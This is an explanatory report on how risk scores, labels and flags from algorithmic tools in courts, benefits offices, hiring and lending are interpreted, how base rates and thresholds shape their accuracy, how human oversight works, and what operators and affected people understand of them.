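# How people interpret and act on algorithmic decisions, and what human oversight achieves

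## What do algorithms put in front of people, and who has to act on it?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer program or a fixed scoring formula to assess people's cases. Courts, welfare offices, employers, lenders, health insurers and work platforms all use it. Sometimes the program settles a case by itself. More often, a person has to decide after seeing its output, and lawmakers and agencies count on that person to catch the program's mistakes. Whether people can catch them depends on what they understand of the output, when they follow it, and how much they are free to change.

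The programs are often simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use appear to rely on older statistical techniques rather than machine learning. In this report, the *output* is what the algorithm produces, and the *affected person* is the defendant, claimant or applicant whose case it is. The *operator*, such as a judge, caseworker or recruiter, sees the output and makes the decision. A *reviewer* checks an existing output or decision, either routinely or because somebody complained.

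### The forms an output takes

The simplest output is a probability. For example, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a model that used data such as age, sex, education, health and past employment to estimate each job seeker's probability of finding work.

COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that an offender will reoffend, reports a person's score as a decile, one of ten equal parts of a reference population ranked by score. Someone in decile 8 scores higher than about 70% of that population. Decile 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. When New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services checked COMPAS on people on probation, the rearrest rate was 9.1% in decile 1 and 64.1% in decile 10.

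A risk label replaces a numerical score with a word. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores each prisoner with a tool named PATTERN and converts the points into a label of "minimum", "low", "medium" or "high". In the Bureau's *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, the label "high" for general reoffending starts at 55 points for men and at 53 for women, who are scored on a separate scale.

A flag, which marks a case for attention, is cruder still. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) flags some requests for an advance on the first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee doesn't see a score and isn't told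 that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias.

Some tools also recommend an action. One is IPIC, which applies business rules to immigration records and recommends what staff should consider doing next, according to a Home Office description quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and the Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

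In the most automated cases, the algorithm's output is the decision. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received grades below their teachers' predictions, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

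### Somebody chooses the threshold

Labels and flags usually begin as a probability or a point total. Somebody has to set a threshold to turn that number into a label or flag, and treat cases on either side of it differently.

The AMS, Austria's public employment service, set two thresholds to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. Those with more than a 66% chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months went into group A and were to get less support, because they would probably manage without it. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years went into group C, for whom the agency considered its expensive programmes a poor investment. Everyone else went into group B and had priority for funding. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a 2020 document analysis, points out that a single percentage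 point could decide whether a person got full support.

It is unclear how the two lines were chosen, because the model's developer and the AMS gave different explanations. The developer wrote that it had picked the values that maximised the sum of sensitivity (the share of people who find work whom the model identifies correctly) and specificity (the same share among people who do not). The AMS later told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that it had placed the lines so that doubtful cases would fall into group B, where a mistake would harm the job seeker least. The AMS also chose the time spans of seven months and two years, but the developer's documents do not explain why.

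The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in American courts, estimates whether a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or be arrested again. APPR, the initiative that supports the tool, lists nine factors in *How the PSA Works*, including age, pending charges and earlier failures to appear. Court staff add up points and convert them into two scores from 1 to 6 and a "violence flag", which applies from four points out of a possible seven, according to APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The scores and flag don't include a recommendation to the judge. Each locality writes a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the contents of every box to a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others.

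Localities fill in the grid differently. The Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts a defendant who scores 5 on both scales in the second of three levels. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same scores in the highest of five. For COMPAS, Brenne suggests in *Meaning and Treatment Implications of COMPA Core Scales* reading deciles 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 upwards as high, but adds that each agency will need to find its own "comfort levels". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that setting a threshold is a normative matter, not an empirical one. Data can show how many people of each kind a given threshold will flag, but not how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime.

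### A thousand claims

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 50 of the claims are fraudulent. A tool flags 40 of the fraudulent claims and 95 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the thing being predicted is true, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The 95 flagged honest claims are *false positives* and the 10 missed frauds are *false negatives*. The tool catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 10% of honest claimants, which sounds respectable. Yet of its 135 flags only 40 are right, about 30%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 19 to 1, so a small slice of the honest group is still larger than most of the fraudulent one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone:

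$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.80\times 0.05}{0.80\times 0.05+0.10\times 0.95}\approx 0.30$$

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate of fraud, even when the tool stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, two flags in three would be right, but if 10 were, only about one in thirteen would be. A relative figure therefore gives an operator little information. DWP reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. At three times the base rate, 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong if the base rate were 1%, and 40 would be wrong if it were 20%.

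Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way. The imaginary tool is right about 895 claims in 1,000, while a tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 950 and catch no fraud.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the AMS model from its published coefficients and tested it on survey and employment records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, collected from 2014 onwards. With the 66% threshold, the model classified 67% of the test cases correctly. The reported error rates imply that only about a third of these young people found work in time, so putting everyone in the supported group would have been correct about as often. Half of those the model classified as likely to find work did not find it in time. The sample is small, young and from one city, and the full AMS model was more elaborate than the published version, so the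 exact figures may not hold for Austria as a whole.

Achterhold and colleagues also show that the two kinds of error affect different people. Supporting somebody who would have found work anyway costs the agency money, while refusing support to somebody who needed it harms the job seeker. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as it does with the benefit claims. If the agency raised the threshold until the tool flagged only 25 of the frauds and 20 honest claims, more than half of the flags would be right, but half of the fraud would go through.

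*Calibration* is a separate property. A tool is well calibrated if about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. If the imaginary tool had printed "30%" beside each of its 135 flags and "1%" beside the rest, it would be calibrated almost perfectly, and seven flags in ten would still be wrong. Operators go wrong when they read a flag, or the words "high risk", as "probably guilty". The DCJS found good calibration, with rearrest rates close to the expected rates from decile to decile, but the rate among people labelled high risk was 53.8%, so nearly half of them had no recorded rearrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration at all. Most report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one.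 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. The published values for six American pretrial instruments range from 0.64 to 0.73.

The example assumes we know which claims are fraudulent, but agencies rarely do. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when the employee then refuses payment. The model is therefore judged against the employee's decision, and if the employee wrongly turns down an honest claimant, the referral still counts as correct.

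### Advice, sign-off and full automation

The same output can be used in a decision in different ways. It may be *advice* that the operator weighs with other information, as the PSA scores are meant to be. It may be a proposed decision that takes effect once a person approves it. Or it may take effect with no person playing a meaningful part, which makes it a *solely automated decision*, a category the law treats separately. *Human oversight* means that a person monitors the outputs and has the power to reject, change or stop them.

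These arrangements are harder to tell apart in practice than in principle. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced HART, a tool that labelled suspects as low, moderate or high risk. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS writes that in practice they frequently followed the tool. It doesn't say how often, and frequent agreement could also mean that the tool was frequently right. The EDPS's broader point, which doesn't depend on this case, is that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it.

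This boundary was at issue in the AMS case. Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before the national launch, partly because it believed the system made prohibited automated decisions. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed on 1 September 2025 and confirmed that AMS advisers had kept full authority to decide, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). By then AMS had deleted the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes the agency's head as saying he will not revive the tool.

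A single system can also combine arrangements. DWP says its model makes no automated decisions, which is fair for flagged requests, but its fairness assessment compares those with requests that are "approved automatically". In the example of a thousand claims, an operator who sees only the 135 flagged ones can clear the 95 honest claimants, and can also wrongly clear some of the 40 frauds, but will never see the 10 frauds among the other 865. This kind of review can correct only false positives. That may well be the right choice for a benefit, since an honest claimant in need of money has more to lose than the department does, and DWP says the median delay is one day for referred requests that it later approves.

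### Why agencies and lawmakers want a person involved

The most common reason for involving a person is to correct errors. DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" in its system, and the EDPS describes growing support for human involvement as protection against bias and misclassification. Correcting errors is demanding in the example, where the operator has to find the 95 wrong flags among 135 without dismissing the 40 right ones.

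To manage that, the operator needs facts that the tool did not have, so a further aim is to bring them in. Responding to a report in the Guardian, a DWP spokesperson said that a caseworker always looks at "all available information", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In an example from APPR, a defendant with no criminal record who faces a charge of first-degree violence will score very low on the PSA, but the judge can see the charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add remorse and gang tattoos to the list of things that a judge may notice and a database may omit. They also note that a person who is open to such cues is open to irrelevant ones, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, so the extra information helps only if it outweighs the extra noise.

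Agencies also want somebody to bear responsibility, which a formula cannot do. An official can answer for a refusal, or lose their job over it, provided they had the authority and knowledge to decide otherwise. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to the process to deflect accountability for what their system does.

The last aim is respect for the person judged. The published AMS formula subtracted 0.14 from every woman's score, whatever her prospects in her trade, and counted care obligations against women only. A human decision-maker can ask a woman about her situation and listen to the answer. Even if a caseworker reaches the same decision as the tool, and so doesn't improve accuracy, the claimant may have reason to prefer being heard to getting a letter from a machine.

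## How is understanding of a score measured, and how well do professionals do?

In the example of a thousand claims, most of the flags are wrong. An operator who forgets this may turn away honest claimants, however carefully they read the file. Researchers therefore test how well people understand an output separately from how well they decide with it. Some tests cover how the program turns a person's data into a score. Others cover what the score implies about that person, and somebody can understand one without the other.

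### Ways of asking

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied whether non-experts could learn how an algorithm works. They built a model that used fifteen attributes, including scores on the GRE, an entrance test, to sort applicants to an American master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

In one of their questions, people see a new applicant and predict the algorithm's output: "How would the algorithm categorize this applicant?" There are four possible answers, so someone guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time. Common sense also helps, because an applicant with top marks in everything would do well under almost any admissions rule. A person who predicts every output correctly has learned to imitate the model but may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

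Researchers can also ask people what change would alter the output. For example, would an applicant gain more by raising the GRE verbal score from 150 to 165, or by raising the quantitative score by the same amount? Rejected applicants want to know something similar. However, a correct answer covers only two changes to one profile, and people who guess will be right half the time.

Testing whether people know which inputs mattered is harder. If a researcher asks whether higher grades help, almost everybody will say yes, including people who have learned nothing about the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes and asked, for instance, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. People could then answer only from what they had seen the model do. However, some participants said they couldn't fully trust an algorithm with mystery variables. Hiding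 the names also excludes the beliefs about grades or criminal records that a real operator brings to the job.

To test whether people understand a score, researchers can ask for a frequency: "Of 100 claimants whom this tool flags, how many have committed fraud?" In the example, the answer is about 30. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, used a version of this question in a 2013 experiment with 200 judges, lawyers, probation officers and other court staff. Participants read summaries of six real cases and estimated each offender's chance of rearrest within three years, in steps of ten percentage points. They then saw the offender's risk score, with the rearrest rate for every possible score, and estimated again, which showed how far the score moved their estimates. However, people can copy a percentage from a chart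 without knowing what went into it. The correct answer also depends on the tool, outcome and period, since rearrest and reconviction rates differ for the same people.

The easiest method is to ask people whether they understand. Cheng and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces in full, has eight such statements, including one that the explanations "allow me to judge when I should and should not trust it". Self-ratings work for any system, but they measure confidence rather than understanding. Confidence still matters, because an overconfident operator may stop checking. Some ratings measure only enjoyment, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) sensibly separates statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" from statements about whether the explanations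 helped.

A few researchers have tried to test whether people can tell a good model from a bad one. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, which made identical decisions on the five images shown and differed only in their explanations. This task is closer to what an operator has to do. But the researchers had chosen images on which the more accurate classifiers also gave more reasonable explanations, and staff in a benefits office can't choose their cases that way.

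### What the tests have found

Cheng and colleagues ran their experiment in August 2018 with 199 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to see either a bare list of the attributes or one of four displays. The averages below are calculated from their regression coefficients.

| What participants saw | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rating (of 7) |
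|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Example applicants | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Example applicants, with the calculation | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Inputs they could change | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Inputs they could change, with the calculation | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Even with the best display, people got more than a third of the questions wrong. The paper's text reports a significant gain for all four displays, but the regression shows none for the example applicants alone. Letting people change the inputs raised both their scores and their confidence, but they took almost five minutes longer. People who saw the calculation got about one more answer right but did not feel that they understood more. People with a bachelor's degree also scored about one point higher without rating their understanding higher. Those who were comfortable with technology rated their understanding higher, although they scored no better.

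Other researchers have tested whether people understand fairness metrics, the formulas for checking whether an algorithm treats groups equally. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, began with demographic parity, which requires an employer to make offers to equal fractions of female and male applicants. In one true-or-false item, participants judged whether this rule always lets the employer send offers "exclusively to the most qualified applicants". It does not, because making offers only to the best candidates can break the rule if most of them are of one sex.

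In August 2019, 147 members of the American public answered nine such questions and got 6.2 right on average. Seven of the nine had only two possible answers, so guessing would get three or four of those right. Of the 146 people who described how they had answered, 57 said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness. They averaged fewer than five correct answers, against seven for everyone else. A low score could therefore mean that a person understood the rule but ignored it, though Saha and colleagues think this unlikely because the same people were also worse at explaining the rule in their own words.

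The test was less consistent when Saha and colleagues extended it to three more rules, with 349 people, in early 2020. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for checking whether a test's questions measure the same thing, was 0.71 in the first study and 0.38 in the second, and 0.7 is a common minimum. They dropped the questions that fitted badly, leaving four to eight for each rule, and participants averaged 53% on those. People with a degree scored 14 percentage points above people who had not finished high school. The hardest rule concerned the share of qualified candidates who receive no offer, and several participants couldn't see why an employer would reject qualified people at all.

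*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test. Six of its nine questions require a written answer, because people can recognise a correct option they could not have produced themselves. The researchers gave the test to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, before and after a session of about 17 minutes with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching algorithm treats different groups. The median score rose from 40% to 43%. The HR staff did no better than the job seekers, although assessing candidates is part of their job.

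Verheyden and colleagues write that no validated test exists for understanding of fairness metrics, so their 43% isn't comparable with Saha and colleagues' 53%. Validated questionnaires do exist for perceived understanding, which is easier to measure. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) introduces two scales for how well people feel they understand a model's input data, and a statistical check confirmed that the items on each scale fit together as intended. The check doesn't establish that a person who claims to understand "prior record score" could say what it contains.

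### Why confidence and test scores diverge

One explanation is what psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People think they know how a thing works in more detail than they do, and often discover the gap only when they have to explain it step by step. A familiar-looking chart or a well-known term can also make people feel they understand more than they do.

Verheyden and colleagues' FairAware results fit this account. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, self-rated understanding correlated at 0.51 with prior familiarity with fairness metrics, but at only 0.26 with test scores. Participants who felt overloaded rated their understanding lower, but their scores were not reliably worse. Of the seven people who named the dashboard's causal graph as its most helpful part, two had misread it on the test.

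The illusion cannot be the whole explanation, because a few FairAware participants gave good answers but rated their own understanding low. Cheng and colleagues suspect that seeing the full calculation made people less sure by revealing how complicated the model was. Neither team ran the usual test for the illusion, in which people rate their understanding, try to explain the thing and then rate themselves again. Saha and colleagues came closest, by asking for the rating after the questions and the written explanation. Confidence and scores correlated at 0.39 in their first study and not at all in their second.

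People using a score also misjudge how well they perform. In a 2019 experiment led by Green, participants predicted reoffending with an algorithm's help but could not evaluate their own accuracy or the algorithm's. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports this result.

### What judges and probation officers know

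Research on judges has relied more on surveys and invented cases than on tests like these. The best-known survey comes from Virginia, where a tool scores people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. If the score falls below a threshold, the tool recommends an alternative such as probation or treatment. For *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan wrote to all 161 of the state's circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. Eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its results, and another third said they usually did.

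"Familiar" was the judges' own rating, and none of the questions tested what they knew. The experiments with the public give little reason to take such ratings at face value. Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Resources*, interviewed 24 of the Virginia judges and found that some knew nothing about what the tool did or the evidence behind it. The interviewees had volunteered, so judges with no interest in the tool may well be underrepresented.

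*What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) examined how court staff turn a risk label into a probability. Between December 2020 and June 2021, 309 people read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. About four-fifths of them were probation officers, and most of the rest were judges or magistrates. The researchers randomly varied the boy's race and whether his risk level was "low", "moderate", "high" or "very high". Participants estimated the chance that he would reoffend within a year and said how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

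The estimates rose with the label, and the likelihood of placement rose with the estimates, but the label had no simple, significant effect on placement. McPhee and colleagues conclude that participants followed their own interpretation of the labels rather than any empirical meaning. The researchers excluded 221 people for failing at least one question about the boy's basic details, including 123 who got the risk level wrong or left it out, so the published results describe the more attentive readers.

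### Labels, percentages and deciles

Risk labels are part of the problem because they have no fixed meaning. *Improving Our Risk Communication*, a paper on a tool for predicting reoffending, reports that practitioners strongly prefer labels to numbers but agree little on what each label means or where it begins. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* notes that two tools for assessing the risk of sexual offending can also give the same person different labels.

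A risk label without a number seems to alarm people. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, 155 former jurors judged a hypothetical defendant and predicted the most violence when they weren't given an actual reoffending rate. Even "medium risk" had this effect on its own. The jurors were laypeople, and judges who see hundreds of cases may be less affected.

Eleven of the about fifteen clinicians interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a tool for predicting suicide after self-harm, preferred percentages to labels but wanted more guidance on reading them. In *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, staff in early psychosis services found percentages easy to interpret and used them together with labels. These are again self-ratings, and neither study tested whether the clinicians had interpreted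 the numbers correctly.

People can judge the same probability differently depending on how it is expressed. Ruback and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people saw more risk in "1 in 10" than in "10 percent", and were more willing to confine somebody described as 26% likely to be violent than somebody described as 74% likely not to be. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* reports an experiment with 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who saw either a single risk figure of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range of 30% to 50%. The format made no difference to their decisions, and many read the figure subjectively. A judge may know exactly what 40% means and still have to decide whether it is too high for release, so subjective readings do not necessarily show a failure of comprehension.

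In the experiments described here, professionals saw labels, percentages and point scores rather than deciles, so the results don't show how often judges mistake decile 8 for an 80% chance.

### How "high risk" can mean "probably not"

Virginia's sentencing commission checked its tool in 2012 by counting new felony convictions within three years of release. Garrett and Monahan give the results.

| | Share of the group | Reconvicted |
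|---|---|---|
| Drug offenders, low risk | 63% | 12% |
| Drug offenders, higher risk | 37% | 44% |
| Larceny and fraud offenders, low risk | 43% | 19% |
| Larceny and fraud offenders, higher risk | 57% | 38% |

Of every 100 "higher-risk" drug offenders, 56 had no new felony conviction, and of every 100 "higher-risk" thieves and fraudsters, 62 had none. The label still carries information, since the drug offenders who received it were almost four times as likely to be reconvicted as the low-risk group. But it compares people with one another. The overall rate for drug offenders was

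$$0.63\times 12\% + 0.37\times 44\% \approx 24\%$$

so a person at 44% is well above average and still more likely than not to avoid reconviction. (Some people commit crimes without being caught, so actual reoffending was presumably higher.)

The gap grows when outcomes are rarer. *Integrating static and modifiable risk factors in violence risk assessment* describes a Swedish trial of FoVOx, a tool that estimates whether a forensic psychiatric patient will commit a violent offence within two years of discharge. Among 95 patients, the median probability was 7% and the highest was 40%. The tool nevertheless labelled seven patients "high risk", one of whom was convicted of a violent crime in that time. Clinicians also made their own judgements of the same patients. When the researchers sorted all the ratings into "low" and "medium or high", the clinicians and the tool agreed on 42 of 90 patients,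 barely more than expected by chance. The clinicians may have known things that the tool didn't, so we can't attribute all of the disagreement to a misunderstanding over words.

Relative figures, like DWP's, don't give the actual chance of an outcome. *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, from Palo Alto University, reports an experiment on the Static-99R, a risk tool for sexual offenders. One version of the case described a high-scoring man as having "2.91 times the recidivism rate of the typical sex offender". The description doesn't give the typical rate, which would have to be above 17% for the man's own rate to exceed 50%.

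"High" risk can mean very different chances: at most 40% in the Swedish trial, 38% or 44% in Virginia, and 53.8% for people on probation in New York whom COMPAS labelled high risk. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, which presents an updated FoVOx, recommends that tools report individual probabilities rather than rely mainly on such categories, because the categories hide real differences in risk.

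### What a test score predicts

Verheyden and colleagues could check whether people who score higher on comprehension tests make better decisions, as they should if the tests measure what operators need. They had asked 70 participants to name the group that the job-matching algorithm treated worst, and 42 named it correctly. Neither test scores nor self-rated understanding predicted who answered correctly, but time spent on the tasks did. This is probably because the dashboard showed the worst-scoring groups at a glance, so people could point to one without knowing what the metrics meant. Verheyden and colleagues expect understanding to matter more for harder tasks, such as choosing between metrics or justifying a decision, but they have not yet tested this. With only 70 participants, they could also easily have missed a modest effect.

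Understanding an algorithm doesn't make people trust it. None of Cheng and colleagues' displays changed how much participants trusted the admissions model, even those that taught them the most about it. Some participants wrote that they did not want a machine to make the final decision. In Saha and colleagues' second study, people who scored higher on comprehension liked the fairness rules slightly less, which is reasonable if they had noticed the rules' trade-offs.

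Answers to the frequency question come closest to predicting decisions. In McPhee and colleagues' experiment, participants who gave higher estimates of reoffending were more likely to favour placement away from home. But participants who already wanted to confine the boy could have raised their estimates to match. A wrong estimate can also influence a decision as much as a right one. An operator who reads "high risk" as 80% when the true rate is 40% may confine people because of that mistake, which a single test question would have exposed.

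Judges' decisions also depend on things that comprehension tests don't cover, such as the sentencing options available locally. Seven in ten judges in Garrett and Monahan's survey rated the treatment and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more of them would change their sentences. A judge may understand that a defendant is low risk but have nowhere to send him. One judge wrote that it took thirteen weeks to get a first interview after a referral to the local mental health service.

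## What do the people being scored understand, and what do they find fair?

Unlike a judge who uses a risk tool, the defendant, claimant or applicant may not know that there is a score, and may have to guess what happened from the wording of a letter or how quickly it arrived.

### Who knows that an algorithm took part

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 about eight uses of AI. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, and 24% had heard of tools that assess how likely a person is to repay a loan. But 93% had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life in the UK.

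These figures show whether people had heard of a use, not whether they knew about it in their own case. Some respondents may also know that banks score applicants but not think of the score as AI. Surveying what people know about their own cases is harder, because researchers would need the agency's records to check the answers. Claimants can't always find out by asking, either, because DWP doesn't tell even its own caseworkers when the model has referred a request.

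The share of people concerned about AI in welfare rose from 44% in the 2022/23 survey to 59% in 2024. Far fewer had heard of it, so most of the worried respondents can't have known of the practice before the survey.

When nobody explains a decision, people come up with their own explanations, which researchers often call folk theories. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports interviews with job seekers who took instant rejections as a sign that AI had screened them out. They believed that the system had reduced them to keyword matches, and one called the modern job search "soul-crushing". An instant rejection suggests automation, since nobody reads a CV in seconds, but a simple rule that rejects everybody without a required licence is just as fast as a keyword search. An applicant who wrongly blames keyword matching may rewrite a CV that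 didn't cause the rejection.

Beliefs about algorithms can also deter people from applying for a job, before any decision is made about them. In a 2023 Pew survey cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, cites experimental evidence that qualified women may not apply if they know about gender bias in algorithms.

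### What borrowers did when they saw their score

Credit is unusual because many people can look up their own score. American lenders commonly use the FICO score, which a private company calculates from records such as a person's debts, payment history and length of credit use. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) tested what happens when a lender encourages people to look at their score.

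The experiment covered 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender, from June 2015 to June 2017. All of them could see their score on the lender's website, next to two "reason codes" naming the main factors behind it. About nine in ten, chosen at random, also received quarterly emails telling them that the score was available. The emails did not contain the score itself. The 2019 manuscript of the paper gives these results:

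| Outcome | Without emails | Effect of the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed the score page within two years | 19.0% | +12.4 percentage points |
| Had a payment 30 or more days late, after one year | 17.5% | −0.7 percentage points |
| Average credit score, after one year | 676 | +0.7 |
| Knew the range their score was in, after one year | 51.5% | +7.1 percentage points |

The effect on late payments looks tiny, but fewer than half of the people who were sent emails opened one in the first year. In that year, the emails raised the share who viewed the score page by only 8.1 percentage points. If they changed payments solely by getting people to view the page, the whole effect must come from that small group, whose rate of late payment would have fallen by

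$$\frac{0.7}{0.081}\approx 9\ \text{percentage points,}$$

or about half the rate in the control group. This estimate applies to people who looked because of an email, not to borrowers in general. It is also too high if the email itself reminded some people to pay. Homonoff and colleagues looked for signs of this. Some borrowers stopped receiving emails after three quarters, and a year later their payment records did not differ significantly from those of borrowers who still received them. This makes repeated reminders an unlikely explanation, though the early emails may still have had an effect of their own.

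Late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, compared with an average of 0.4 points among everyone else. The overall effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, but the small gain in credit scores largely lasted.

A survey one year into the experiment suggests why people changed their behaviour. Borrowers who had received emails were 3.4 percentage points less likely to overestimate their score, but no less likely to underestimate it. They did not know more about credit in general. Over 90% of the control group could already identify all but one of the listed habits as good or bad for a score, but many lacked an accurate idea of their own standing. Homonoff and colleagues roughly estimate that better knowledge of one's own score accounts for between a quarter and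 a half of the fall in late payments. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, less than 1% of those invited, and they were older and had higher scores than the rest.

The reason codes probably don't explain the whole effect. For 30% of borrowers, the codes gave no direct hint about what to do (one was "Length of time accounts have been established"), yet late payments fell among these borrowers too. People can therefore use a score without knowing how the program calculates it, provided they know whether it is good or bad and already know what improves it. Someone with a risk score in a criminal case knows neither. The credit data did not cover income or savings, so some borrowers may have paid on time by cutting back elsewhere.

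### Reasons for a refusal

Since 1976, American law has required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), these notices are meant to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their application or correct an error. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.

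The rules leave the lender some choice in how to pick the reasons. It may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and an applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
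|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Payment history | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 82 | 100 |

The applicant loses the most points on debt (15) when compared with people who just passed, and on length of residence (18) when compared with all applicants. Both explanations are true, but the applicant can try to pay off debt, while length of residence only grows with time.

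The notice can also be very brief. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from a trade association, quotes the official commentary on the rule, under which a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads only the shorter phrase has to guess whether the period was too short or too long, and neither phrase states how many years would have been enough.

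There appears to be no published test of whether refused applicants understand these notices, although lenders have been sending them for half a century. The nearest evidence concerns other financial documents. In a 2010 study cited by Homonoff and colleagues, Lacko and Pappalardo found that many consumers misunderstood key terms in the mortgage cost disclosures that American law required. The Federal Reserve reported in 2011 that small wording changes in financial disclosures could greatly improve understanding, but that some content remained hard to convey even in plain language. A simple test would be to show refused applicants a denial notice and ask them what counted against them and what they would change.

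### What people call fair

An applicant can understand why a lender refused her and still think the reason unjust, so researchers measure perceived fairness separately from understanding, usually by asking for a rating. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular questionnaire by Colquitt, an organisational psychologist, which covers the result, the process, how respectfully people were treated and what information they received. Other researchers ask a single question about how fair a decision is. This is quick, but two people who give the same low rating may object to different things.

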